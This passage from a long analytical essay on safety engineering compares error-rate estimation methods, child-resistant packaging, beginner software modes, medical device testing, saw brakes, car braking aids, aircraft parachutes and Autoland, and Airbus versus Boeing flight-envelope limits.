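The multipliers are less precise than they look. SPAR-H takes many of its values from THERP, a 1983 handbook of error rates for nuclear plant work, but the closest THERP entries that Boring and Blackman list for low experience only double the error rate. The difference between ×10 for diagnosis and ×3 for action comes from expert judgement. The halving for high experience also has a weak basis, because in the 1995 version of the method it came from a THERP figure comparing skilled workers with novices, whereas SPAR-H applies it to an ordinary operator's error rate. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the conditions may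 not be independent and that their effects may not multiply.

Laumann and Rasmussen think the SPAR-H multiplier for low experience is too small. They also object to using six months as the line between low and normal experience, and would rather count how often operators have done or practised the task. They suggest a multiplier of 50 for someone with no training on the task, but describe their proposals as work in progress. At that value, a novice would get half of all diagnoses wrong, 100 times the expert's rate.

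For HEART, Bell and Williams looked through about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria, which included error data and at least ten people in each experimental condition. They left the multipliers for 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, including the one for inexperience. They kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so an unchanged multiplier doesn't necessarily have new evidence behind it. They think the remaining doubts are about how large the effects are, not whether they exist.

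Researchers have also compared whole error estimates with real data. In the test of 30 analysts, ten used HEART, ten THERP and ten a method called JHEDI to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks. Boring and colleagues report that on average 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. A separate study found that HEART's estimates for helicopter and aircraft crews were also within a factor of ten. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a very safe task from a very risky one. But the novice and the expert in the table differ by factors of 3 to 20, so the typical inaccuracy of an estimate may be as large as the difference the designer wants to measure. The 30 tasks also excluded knowledge-based actions, which novices struggle with most.

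SPAR-H was not part of that test, but *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compared it and several other methods with the performance of four crews in a nuclear plant simulator. Most methods ranked the tasks by difficulty largely correctly, but many teams of analysts underestimated the hardest task, which all four crews failed. SPAR-H's estimates varied more between teams of analysts than the other methods' did. Four crews are too few to check an error rate of one in 100, and because all the operators were licensed, the study could not show how much worse a novice would do.

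The ratio between novice and expert error rates may be more reliable than either rate, since an analyst who is too pessimistic about one will probably be too pessimistic about the other. However, these tests compared whole error rates and did not isolate the effect of experience, so it is sensible to try a range of multipliers. If the true ratio is 2, as THERP suggests, the novice needs a barrier that fails at most one time in 20. If it is 100, the limit is one time in 1,000. If both barriers cost about the same, the designer doesn't need to determine which ratio is correct.

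HEART also accounts for time pressure, which can multiply the error rate by about 11. An expert in a great hurry would have an error rate of 0.033 on the restart, compared with 0.009 for a novice who can take her time. Giving people more time may therefore prevent more errors than giving them more training.

### Child-resistant caps

A designer can sometimes use a difference in skill as a barrier. Medicine bottles in the United States must keep small children out but let older adults in, and the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission tests them for both.

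The children are between 42 and 51 months old, and the testers work through groups of 50, up to a total of 200 if the early results are not clear enough. Two children at a time get five minutes to open the package. The tester then opens one in front of any child who has failed, without explaining how, and says that the children may use their teeth. Those who failed get another five minutes. The package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still have not opened it by the end.

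Blister packs need a different rule, because a child who gets one pill out may not be harmed. The child counts as having opened the pack only after getting to more than eight pills, or to the number that could cause serious injury, if that is lower. The pack can therefore still protect a child who opens part of it.

For most packages, the other half of the test uses 100 adults aged 50 to 70. They have five minutes to open the package using the printed instructions, and then one minute to open it again and close it properly. At least 90% must succeed. Until the 1990s the panel consisted of adults aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if many older people couldn't open it.

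A child-resistant cap should require an action that adults can do easily but small children find hard to work out, such as pushing down while turning. A stiffer cap would fail, because a determined four-year-old may have a stronger grip than a 70-year-old with arthritis.

A child-resistant cap can pass its tests even if one child in five opens it and one older adult in ten cannot. The panel of older adults includes no one over 70, although many people over 70 take medicine every day. Testers also exclude adults with obvious disabilities and those who can't open either of two ordinary packages. A cap that passes may therefore be unusable for some of the people who need the medicine most.

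### Training wheels for a word processor

Software designers can give beginners and experts different versions of the same product. In 1984 John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers, researchers at IBM, tried this with a commercial word processor. They had noticed that beginners often chose an advanced function by accident and then got stuck in a part of the program they didn't understand. Carroll and Carrithers made a "training wheels" version in which the advanced functions still appeared in the menus, but choosing one produced only a message that it was unavailable.

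One group of beginners learned on the full program and another on the restricted "training-wheels" version, and both had to type and print a simple document. The training-wheels group learned substantially faster, did better work and scored higher on a later test of how well they understood the program.

The restricted version let people choose the wrong menu item but made that choice harmless, so it was fail-safe rather than error-proof. This suits knowledge-based behaviour well, since a beginner often has to try something to find out what it does.

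The experiment compared the two versions on a task that needed none of the blocked functions, so the restrictions did not hinder the beginners. The training-wheels version would have been useless to someone who needed to merge a mailing list. In 1987 Richard Catrambone and Carroll moved learners from the restricted version to the full program, and they did at least as well on the later tasks as people who had used the full program from the start. This makes it less likely that training wheels only postpone the difficult part. But both studies used a word processor, where a wrong choice wastes time, and they don't show that a surgeon or a pilot would benefit similarly.

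A medicine bottle has no way to identify its user, so anyone who can work the cap can open it. A word processor can offer different versions to different users, but someone has to decide which version each user gets.

### Medical devices and separate user groups

A hospital nurse may use an infusion pump 20 times a day, while a patient at home may use one for the first time after a short lesson. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, requires manufacturers to describe the intended users. It defines a user group as intended users who differ from the others in ways likely to affect use, such as age, culture, expertise or how they interact with the device. The manufacturer then identifies the situations in which an error could lead to harm and tests the finished design in those situations.

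In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group in the final test of a device. Participants should represent the people who will use the device and get only the training that real users will get. If nurses and patients use the same pump, the manufacturer should test it with at least 15 of each.

A short calculation shows why the groups should be separate. Suppose one patient in ten sets the dose wrongly and nurses almost never do. Among 15 patients, the chance that at least one makes the error is:

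**1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79**

If the manufacturer instead tests a mixed group of 12 nurses and three patients, the chance drops to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The test would probably miss an error that affects a tenth of all patients, and the nurses' success would make the pump look safe.

Fifteen people per group are still too few to find rare errors. If one patient in 100 makes an error, a test with 15 patients has only a 14% chance of showing it, so a test without errors proves little. Neither the standard nor the guidance sets a pass mark like the 90% for medicine bottles. Instead, the manufacturer has to investigate why each serious error happened and whether a better design could prevent it. This makes sense with such small groups, because even a single error can reveal a confusing display.

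### The least skilled foreseeable user

Designers using any of these methods must decide how unskilled a user to plan for. A common choice is the least skilled user they can reasonably foresee. One reason is that designers usually don't know who will be at the machine, and protection that is good enough for the least skilled user should be good enough for everyone else. Another is fairness, since novices are less able to judge a danger before accepting it and shouldn't bear a risk because of something they had no chance to learn.

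The weakest step in this argument is the claim that what protects the novice is good enough for everyone. The claim is true of a vessel that contains too little liquid to hurt anybody. It is often false when the protection blocks, slows or interrupts the work, because the protection then hinders experts on every use and gives them little benefit.

Suppose a confirmation step takes ten seconds and stops nine in ten uncaught errors, each of which would lose the user an hour. With the earlier invented figures, a beginner makes an error once in 20 uses and misses half of them, for an expected loss of 90 seconds per use. The step saves 81 of those seconds, far more than the ten it takes. An expert makes an error once in 200 uses and misses a tenth of them, so the expected loss is only 1.8 seconds per use and the step takes more time than it saves.

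Across all users, the step saves time overall if beginners account for more than about 11% of uses. Below that, the designer would do better to offer it only to beginners, as with the training wheels. If the error wastes 1,000 hours instead of one, the step saves even the expert about 27 minutes per use on average. The objection that safety burdens experts therefore weakens as the possible loss grows, and few carpenters, however skilled, would be better off without a device that can save a thumb.

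The other objection is that "foreseeable" has no clear limit. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". European machinery rules and the EU AI Act use similar definitions. The misuse can be deliberate, and a manufacturer can't claim not to have foreseen that people would stand on chairs or open paint tins with screwdrivers.

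This definition depends on the word "readily" but doesn't specify how predictable the behaviour has to be, and almost anything looks predictable after an accident. IEC 62366-1 sets some limit by excluding "abnormal use", which means deliberately going against normal use in a way that no further reasonable change to the controls could prevent. Deciding which changes are reasonable still requires judgement.

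The objection shows that the limit is vague, but the limit can still be useful. Manufacturers can learn about many kinds of misuse from complaints, repair records and early tests before anyone gets hurt, and ignoring this evidence is hard to excuse. For less likely misuse, the designer can weigh the possible loss against the cost of a barrier. Some protections also reduce the need to predict misuse. If a plant stores no methyl isocyanate, its designer doesn't need to predict all the ways somebody might release it.

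### An expert facing an unfamiliar task

Designing for the least skilled user also may not protect an expert who is doing something new. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, causing vibration and smoke in the cockpit. The pilots shut down the right engine, which was working. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

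The captain had flown for more than 13,000 hours, but only 23 on this version of the 737. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that he suspected the right engine partly because of what he knew about aircraft air conditioning. His reasoning might have been right for other aircraft he had flown, but it was wrong for this one. When the crew throttled back the right engine, the smoke and vibration happened to ease, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Having a second engine protects an aircraft when one fails, unless the crew shuts down the working engine by mistake.

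Judged by total flying hours, this captain was not the least skilled foreseeable pilot, but he was close to a beginner at this task. Unlike a real beginner, he also had a set of rules that had worked well for him elsewhere and that he had little reason to doubt.

HEART multiplies the error rate when a task is unfamiliar, by up to about 17 according to Bell and Williams. On the vessel restart, an expert in a completely unfamiliar situation would have an error rate of 0.003 × 17 = 0.051, almost six times the 0.009 of a novice doing the routine job. A novice in the same unfamiliar situation would have a rate of about 0.15, so experience still helps. But an analyst using SPAR-H's six-month rule could give the expert the usual 0.005 for diagnosis, while Laumann and Rasmussen would give him 0.5 if he had no training on the task. These numbers are rough at best, because the test of HEART left out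 knowledge-based actions.

The principle should therefore be to plan for the least skilled foreseeable *use*, which may involve the most experienced user facing something new. Typing for 100 hours doesn't show that a user can merge a mailing list, so it would be safer for a program to unlock each function after the user has practised it than to remove all the training wheels at that point. In emergencies that almost nobody gets to practise, experts need much the same protection as novices: a clear display of what the machine is doing, time to check a diagnosis, and a way to reverse the first action if it is wrong.

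## Default protections and user-dependent safeguards

A default protection works without any choice, knowledge or action by the user. An airbag is one, because it inflates in a crash even if the user does nothing. A user-dependent safeguard works only if the user notices something, understands it or does something. A seat belt is user-dependent because the user has to fasten it. A clear cockpit display is too, because it protects only a pilot who looks at it and understands it. The same applies to a way to reverse an action, which helps only someone who uses it.

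Whether a safeguard depends on the user is separate from whether it is passive or active in Leveson's sense, which concerns how the device works. Automatic emergency braking in a car is active, because sensors have to detect an obstacle and a computer has to apply the brakes, but the driver doesn't have to do anything. A removable saw guard is passive, because it protects fingers just by being in the way, but somebody has to fit it and leave it on.

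| | Default protection | User-dependent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Steering column that collapses in a crash | Removable saw guard |
| Active | Automatic emergency braking | Pressure alarm that an operator has to answer |

A protection is a default if users benefit from it without doing anything, even if they can easily remove it or switch it off. A guard mounted at the factory is therefore a default protection, but the same guard is a user-dependent safeguard if it comes loose in the box for the buyer to attach.

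### The order of measures in ISO 12100 and the EU AI Act

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, sets out three steps for designers. They first make the machine as inherently safe as they can, for example by removing a gap that could crush a hand. They then add guards and other protective devices for the hazards that remain. Information for use, such as warning signs and manuals, comes last and may not replace the earlier steps. The standard uses this order because features built into a machine tend to stay effective, whereas guards can fail or users can get round them, and people may not follow instructions.

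The order of protective measures in ISO 12100 favours default protections, but its steps do not separate them exactly from user-dependent safeguards. A fixed guard that comes off only with a tool is a default protection. An emergency-stop button belongs to the same step, but it does nothing until somebody presses it.

The EU AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9(5), the system's provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add measures to control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the people or organisations that use the system. In choosing these measures, the provider must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect deployers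 to have, and the likely context of use.

Providers could interpret that last requirement in two ways. A company that sells hiring software to small shops might conclude that it needs stronger built-in protection, because a shopkeeper is unlikely to spot a biased ranking, while one that sells to large banks might conclude that a good manual is enough. The rest of the article limits how far the banks' supplier can rely on a manual, because the duty to reduce risks through design applies however well trained the deployer is.

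The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts.

### A saw guard and a saw brake

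A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. A guard covers the blade, but some cuts are impossible with the guard on, such as a groove that goes only partway through a board. Since January 2010, the voluntary US standard has called for a modular guard designed to obstruct the work less than older guards.

The effect of a saw's guard depends on how often people use it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2016) published a telephone survey of 200 owners of saws with modular guards. About two-thirds said the guard was not installed when they got the saw. Most of these owners fitted it before the first cut, but 31% of all respondents often or always worked without it. Among people with more than 20 years' experience, 73% removed it for cuts that do not go all the way through the wood, compared with 49% of those with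 ten years or less.

The respondents had answered advertisements, so these percentages may not hold for saw owners in general. Cutting a groove also requires removing the guard. The avoidable danger is leaving it off afterwards, and only about a third said they usually refitted it for the next cut that allowed it. Tradespeople may use guards even less. In *Table Saw Safety Practices*, a survey by the builders' magazine JLC, about 75% of respondents never, rarely or only sometimes used a guard.

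Blade injuries barely changed as new saws with modular guards replaced older ones, which suggests that the guards do not work well in practice. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2023), the Commission estimates that US emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. The rate per 10,000 saws in use also showed no statistically significant trend.

By contrast, the Commission's study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk of injury was about seven times as high on saws without the modular system. Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on staff report regarding table saw safety* reject this figure as contrary to common sense and to more reliable data.

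A rough calculation supports the objection. By 2021 most saws in use had modular guards. If half had them, none did in 2010, and the guard cut the risk to a seventh, injuries should have dropped to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 7 = 57% of the earlier level, or about 17,000 a year. There were also 16% more saws in use, which would bring the figure to about 20,000, still below the lower limit of 24,100 in the Commission's estimate for 2021.

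A much smaller benefit could still have gone undetected, because each year's estimate is uncertain by about 20% and nobody knows how many cuts people made. Buyers of new saws may also have been more careful, in which case the 2017 study would overstate the guard's effectiveness. The guard was often missing, which probably explains part of the result. The Power Tool Institute, a trade association, analysed 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws with modular guards. More than half of those users had taken the guard off.

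A blade brake such as SawStop's leaves the blade uncovered and reacts when skin touches it, so it also works on cuts that require removing the guard. The Commission's staff tested it with a machine that pushed a rubber probe, standing in for a finger, into the spinning blade at one metre per second. They varied an electrical setting to cover a wide range of human bodies. Over 11 runs, the blade cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into the probe. A rival saw from Bosch, which pulled the blade below the table, cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm.

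The Commission proposed a limit of 3.5 mm. Cuts less than 4 mm deep generally heal without complications, and the staff subtracted half a millimetre because the probe had no outer layer of skin.

The depth of the cut is proportional to the speed of the hand. The Commission cites data suggesting that hands seldom approach the blade faster than 0.37 metres per second, which leaves a comfortable margin. But kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user, can pull a hand into the blade faster than the test speed.

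Results from workshops also favour the brake. SawStop reported over 7,000 activations without a severe injury. About 9% of medically treated blade injuries are amputations, so 7,000 such injuries would have included more than 600 amputations. This comparison somewhat overstates the brake's benefit, because some of the activations would have been light touches that needed no doctor. SawStop also collected the activation figures itself, and people associated with the company had petitioned for the rule in 2003.

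The rule would have required all new table saws in the United States to meet the 3.5 mm limit. The Commission estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. However, it withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 and would have to publish a new one to revisit the matter (Federal Register, 2025). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* cites unnecessary costs, consumer choice and competition as general grounds for dropping such rules. US buyers can therefore still choose between a saw with a brake and a cheaper one without.

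### Automatic braking and lane keeping

Comparing saw guards with saw brakes makes it hard to isolate the effect of relying on the user, because the two work so differently. Cars allow a closer comparison, because some only warn the driver of an imminent collision, while others also brake automatically.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crash rates in 22 US states for cars with and without these systems. Her 2017 paper, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, reported that cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than comparable cars without it. With automatic braking as well, the reduction was 50%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56% respectively.

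In these data, adding a default protection to the warning roughly doubled the benefit. Both groups of buyers paid for optional safety equipment, so although people who do this may be more careful drivers, that is less likely to explain the difference between the groups.

Later research with far more cars gives a similar figure. Using data on 98 million vehicles, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which the US government and carmakers pool data, reported in 2025 that automatic braking with a warning had reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% overall. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

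Lane-keeping aids have done much less. They warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, and many also nudge the car back. In 2022 PARTS estimated that lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance together led to 8% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

Drivers switched off lane systems more often than systems to prevent front crashes. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS reported on 983 vehicles that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the vehicles that had it, but lane systems were on in only 51% of the vehicles that had them.

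The off switch does not seem to explain lane keeping's small benefit. If lane keeping reduced crashes by 8% while half the drivers had it off, it would reduce them by about 16% among drivers who left it on. The same adjustment for automatic braking gives 53%. Both estimates assume that drivers who leave a system on have the same crash risk as those who turn it off, and that the shares from the IIHS survey also apply to the cars in the PARTS data. So even with every system switched on, lane keeping would prevent a much smaller proportion of its target crashes than automatic braking would.

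A likelier reason is that a lane-keeping aid still depends heavily on the driver. A nudge may be enough for someone who glanced at a phone, but a driver who has fallen asleep may drift out of the lane again. Automatic braking, by contrast, can prevent a crash in a second or two without the driver's help.

The share of drivers who use lane systems can change. IIHS has since found them switched on in nearly nine in ten vehicles, after carmakers replaced many of the irritating beeps with gentler signals. EU rules instead require new cars to have both automatic braking and emergency lane keeping. The systems come back on each time the driver starts the car, so a driver who dislikes them has to switch them off on every trip.

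### A parachute and an automatic landing

Cirrus light aircraft carry a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. The pilot pulls a handle in the cabin ceiling, and a rocket pulls the parachute out. Unlike an ordinary landing, this takes little skill, and a passenger could do it too. The difficult part is deciding in time, because the aircraft loses height before the parachute supports it properly. The handbook for early SR22 models puts this loss at about 400 feet from level flight and 920 feet from a spin.

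Mustafa Alaziz, Adrienne Stolfi and Dean Olson studied 268 Cirrus accidents from 2001 to 2016 in *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident in Cirrus Aircraft Crashes* (2017). Pilots used the parachute in 57 of the accidents, of which eight (14%) were fatal. They did not use it in the other 211, of which 82 (39%) were fatal. After adjusting for other differences between the accidents, the researchers estimated that the odds of a fatal accident were about 13 times as high when pilots did not use the parachute.

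The exact ratio may be unreliable because pilots who pull the handle face different emergencies from those who don't, and a study of accident records can adjust only for what investigators wrote down. The raw figures suggest that about 50 of the 82 fatal accidents might have been survivable if using the parachute had reduced the share of accidents that were fatal to 14%. In some of those accidents, though, the aircraft was too low for the parachute to help, while in others the pilot had enough height but did not pull the handle.

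Garmin's Autoland takes control of an aircraft, chooses an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control, and lands. It is a default protection in certain emergencies, when it starts without anyone's decision. A passenger can also start it by pressing a button, which makes it a user-dependent safeguard that requires almost no skill.

Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's chief executive, cited in Daleo's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the system started on its own when the pressure fell below a safe level. The pilots put on oxygen masks and, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, decided to leave the system engaged.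 It landed the aircraft near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

Early accounts of the landing differed. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported that the pilot could no longer fly, but a later update called the landing a deliberate decision by the crew. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) cites the US aviation regulator, which said only that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated".

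Both pilots were conscious and could have taken over, so the flight did not test Autoland when it matters most, with pilots unable to fly. It does illustrate why automatic activation is useful, because a pilot short of oxygen may not notice the problem. At 23,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen may have only a few minutes of clear thinking, and poor judgement is one of the first symptoms.

One landing can't show how reliable Autoland is. It first received approval in 2020, and according to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, so emergencies that trigger it are rare. These records also can't show whether it is better than the parachute, because the two deal with different emergencies. Autoland needs an aircraft that can still fly, whereas the parachute can also save people after an engine failure over mountains or a collision in the air.

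### Do default protections help everyone equally?

Beginners tend to catch fewer of their errors than experts do, so a user-dependent safeguard is likely to help them least. The argument for default protections is that they don't depend on the user's ability, so they should stop the same proportion of errors whoever makes them.

Suppose again that a beginner makes 50 errors in 1,000 uses and an expert makes five. Suppose also that a warning prompts the beginner to correct 30% of errors in time and the expert 80%, while an automatic brake stops 90% for both.

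| Protection | Beginner's harmful errors per 1,000 uses | Expert's harmful errors per 1,000 uses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Warning | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Automatic brake | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The warning helps both people but leaves the beginner 35 times as likely to be harmed as the expert, up from ten times. The brake keeps the ratio at ten and reduces the difference between them from 45 harmful errors to 4.5. "More equally" therefore means that both get the same proportional reduction, though the beginner still faces more risk.

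The evidence for this argument is indirect. The main crash figures from Cicchino and PARTS do not separate new drivers from experienced ones, and SawStop's activation figures do not show who was using the saw. These studies show that default protections can work well on average, but not how their benefits vary with users' skill.

The saw survey also contradicts the premise that experts always get more from a user-dependent safeguard. Experienced owners took the guard off more often than beginners, perhaps because they make more complicated cuts or because years without an accident have made them confident. This changes the argument more than it weakens it, since the safeguard's benefit still varies from user to user, and a default protection helps both the expert who has stopped using the guard and the beginner who never learned to fit it.

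Default protections can also favour skilled users. The saw's brake needs no skill to operate, but how well it protects users may depend on what they were doing when the accident happened. If beginners cause more kickbacks, their hands may more often hit the blade at speeds above the test speed, where the brake protects less well.

### Cost, false alarms and annoyed users

A default protection helps only people who have the product, and price can keep the product from those who most need the protection. The Commission expected the price of the cheapest portable table saws to more than double, to at least $400, and portable saw prices in general to rise by $285 to $700.

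Whether the brake is worth its price depends on the risk of injury over the saw's life. The Commission's figures show 559 injuries a year per 100,000 portable saws. These saws last about ten years, so each has about a 5.6% chance of injuring someone. A brake that is 90% effective, as the Commission assumes, would prevent about five injuries per 100 saws, at a cost of about $5,700 to $14,000 per injury prevented, not counting replacement parts. That seems reasonable, since one injury in 11 is an amputation.

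Individual buyers differ widely from the average, though. Someone who makes ten cuts a year gets far less for the money than a carpenter does. Some people would respond to the higher price by keeping an old saw or using a more dangerous tool. The Commission acknowledged this, but calculated that the rule would still be worthwhile even if it were only 70% effective. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) calls the analysis of the effects on small businesses deficient. The office's chief counsel had earlier suggested letting manufacturers sell saws without a brake as long as they also sold one with it. That would preserve choice, but it would leave the cheapest saws, which beginners may be most likely to buy, without the default protection.

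Default protections can activate when there is no danger, a problem that user-dependent safeguards often avoid because a person who sees that an alarm is wrong can ignore it. When SawStop's brake fires because the wood is wet, the owner has to buy a new brake cartridge and usually a new blade. In traffic, a false activation can harm someone else. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in 2022 into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of automatic braking for no apparent reason.

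Even when a car brakes correctly, the driver behind can hit it. Cicchino found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. Suppose that, without the system, a group of cars would run into others 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. With it, they would run into others 50 times and be hit 120 times. They would run into others 50% less often, but their total crashes would fall by only 15%, from 200 to 170.

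New equipment also brings new ways to fail. The rocket in a Cirrus can injure rescuers if it is still unfired after a crash. A misaligned camera can be harder for a driver to notice than a missing guard is for a saw user. Leveson recommends designing interlocks, devices that block an action until conditions are safe, so that the hazardous function stops if the interlock fails. Similarly, SawStop saws will not start if the electronics detect a fault in the brake.

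Users who find a protection annoying may get rid of it. Leveson advises making it quick and easy to return the system to operation, because people are then less likely to bypass the protection. SawStop's destructive brake does worse here than a newer system from the Felder Group, which senses an approaching hand and uses magnets to drop the blade below the table within milliseconds. But Felder offered it only on its most expensive sliding saw, at over $25,000. The Commission thought that few owners would bypass a brake, because it does not interfere with ordinary cutting. Experience with lane-keeping aids suggests that low rates of bypassing are plausible for a protection that acts only when needed, but doubtful for one that interrupts users every day.

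These objections make the choice depend on the protection's price, how often it acts wrongly, the consequences when it does, and how many people switch it off, all of which can be measured. They don't make user-dependent safeguards better in general, since people also remove guards, and warnings also give false alarms. The figures for cars already include the effect of any tendency of drivers to rely on the system and take less care.

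### Where training and warnings remain the best measure

The Commission prefers design because a warning has to reach people, persuade them and keep persuading them when they are tired or under stress. It considers warnings most suitable as a supplement, unless redesign or guarding is not feasible. Asking a user to approve each of an AI agent's commands has the same weakness as a warning.

Sometimes a safeguard that depends on the user is the only one available. About 10 million table saws were in use in the United States in 2021, and most had no brake. The Commission estimates that large cabinet saws last 24 years on average, so even if a rule requiring brakes on new saws took effect tomorrow, many people would still have saws without them for decades. These people can reduce their risk by using the guard whenever the cut allows it and learning to make other cuts safely. Where they keep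 the guard may matter too. In the Commission's survey, 5% of owners who stored it on the saw always worked without it, compared with 47% of those who kept it somewhere other than on or near the saw. Some owners in the second group had probably put the guard away because they never meant to use it, so moving it back would not change all their habits.

Training also has to cover hazards that a default protection leaves out. A blade brake does not prevent kickback, which can throw a board at the user's face or body even if no finger touches the blade. Untrained home users may not realize how little they know about operating their saws, according to a 2006 Commission memo quoted in Popular Woodworking. The magazine adds that the basic cuts are easy and build confidence, and that many injuries happen when people go beyond them. An optional course is therefore likely to miss many of the people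 who would benefit most. A short lesson given when a beginner first wants to cut a groove would be better timed.

Training is also the better choice when the right action depends on facts that a machine can't judge well. If a Cirrus's engine stops over a forest, using the parachute is a good idea, but it could be a worse one when the aircraft is within easy reach of a runway. An automatic trigger would have to distinguish these cases reliably, because a false activation would deprive the pilot of control over an aircraft that could still be flown.

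In the early years many Cirrus pilots died without pulling the parachute handle, and around 2011 the company and the owners' association began to change how they taught its use. Instructors now treat the parachute as an early option rather than a last resort. The rate of fatal accidents dropped considerably in the following years, but other parts of the training also changed, so the parachute lessons can't account for the whole drop. Pilots also rehearse the decision on each take-off by calling out the height at which the parachute becomes usable, so that they have already thought about using it before anything goes wrong.

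## Who may override a protection

A protection that suits most users will sometimes be wrong for a particular user. A patient may need more of a drug than a pump normally allows, or a pilot may have to turn harder than the aircraft's designers thought wise. Designers deal with this in three main ways.

A **hard limit** has no override. A **soft limit** lets the user continue after a warning or some extra effort. An **unlock** removes a limit for users who have proved their competence or status, for example by passing a test or showing that they are adults. GitHub's rule that users must type a project's name before deleting it is a soft limit, because anyone who types the name can go ahead. A word processor that opens each function after the user has practised it uses unlocks.

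With a hard limit, the designer has to foresee every situation in which someone might need to exceed it. A soft limit relies on the user's judgement at the time, and an unlock relies on evidence the user gave earlier, which may be out of date or irrelevant to the task.

### Airbus and Boeing

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the surfaces that steer it. The computers can also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely.

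Airbus sets hard limits that the pilot cannot override. According to Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, the pilot cannot load the aircraft beyond 2.5 G (two and a half times the normal pull of gravity), although the structure has a 50% safety factor and should withstand about 3.8 G. Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023) describes the aim as giving the pilot the best performance while minimising the risk of losing control or overstressing the aircraft. If a pilot about to hit a hillside pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose to the best angle, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. The pilot doesn't have to feel for the limit, which helps because few airline pilots have ever flown near 2.5 G. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that pilots don't need "engineering test pilot skills" to fly the aircraft.

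Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. In *Boeing B-777*, the Boeing engineer Bartley (2001) distinguishes envelope protection, which deters the pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope limiting, which prevents it. If a 777 pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can still turn it with more force. Bartley presents this as a way to tell pilots that they are leaving the normal envelope without stopping them. Boeing also wanted the aircraft to behave as pilots expected from their earlier training.

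Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for the US pilots' union, argued that a hard limit could stop a pilot from avoiding a mountain. Pulling more than 3.8 G may damage the aircraft, but a crash would destroy it. Supporters of this view cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 after engine trouble. It fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. The crew pulled around 5 G to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they were able to land in San Francisco.

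Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have got into the dive, because its computers would have given up height to maintain speed. Both men may be right about this case. The crew did need more than 2.5 G by the end, but a better protection earlier might have prevented that. Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen some other circumstances, and one accident can't show how common those are.

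Rogers suggested a button that would add half a G at each press, up to 3.5 G. Lauber objected that the extra half G could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had data for training pilots to use the button. The second objection is stronger, since even experts would have to work out from scratch how to use an override they had never practised. But hard limits have a similar problem. After some malfunctions an Airbus switches from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the pilot has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind. Airbus has added protections to alternate law since 2020. The 777 also loses its envelope protection after enough failures, so both designs leave pilots with more to do just when they are dealing with a malfunction.

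Safety planners have not settled the dispute. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a recommendation for new aircraft, calls for "hard or soft limits" to protect against low speed, uneven thrust and steep banking.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

In their debate, Airbus and Boeing mostly assume that the computer has correct data. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after their computers received incorrect data. The crashes killed 346 people.

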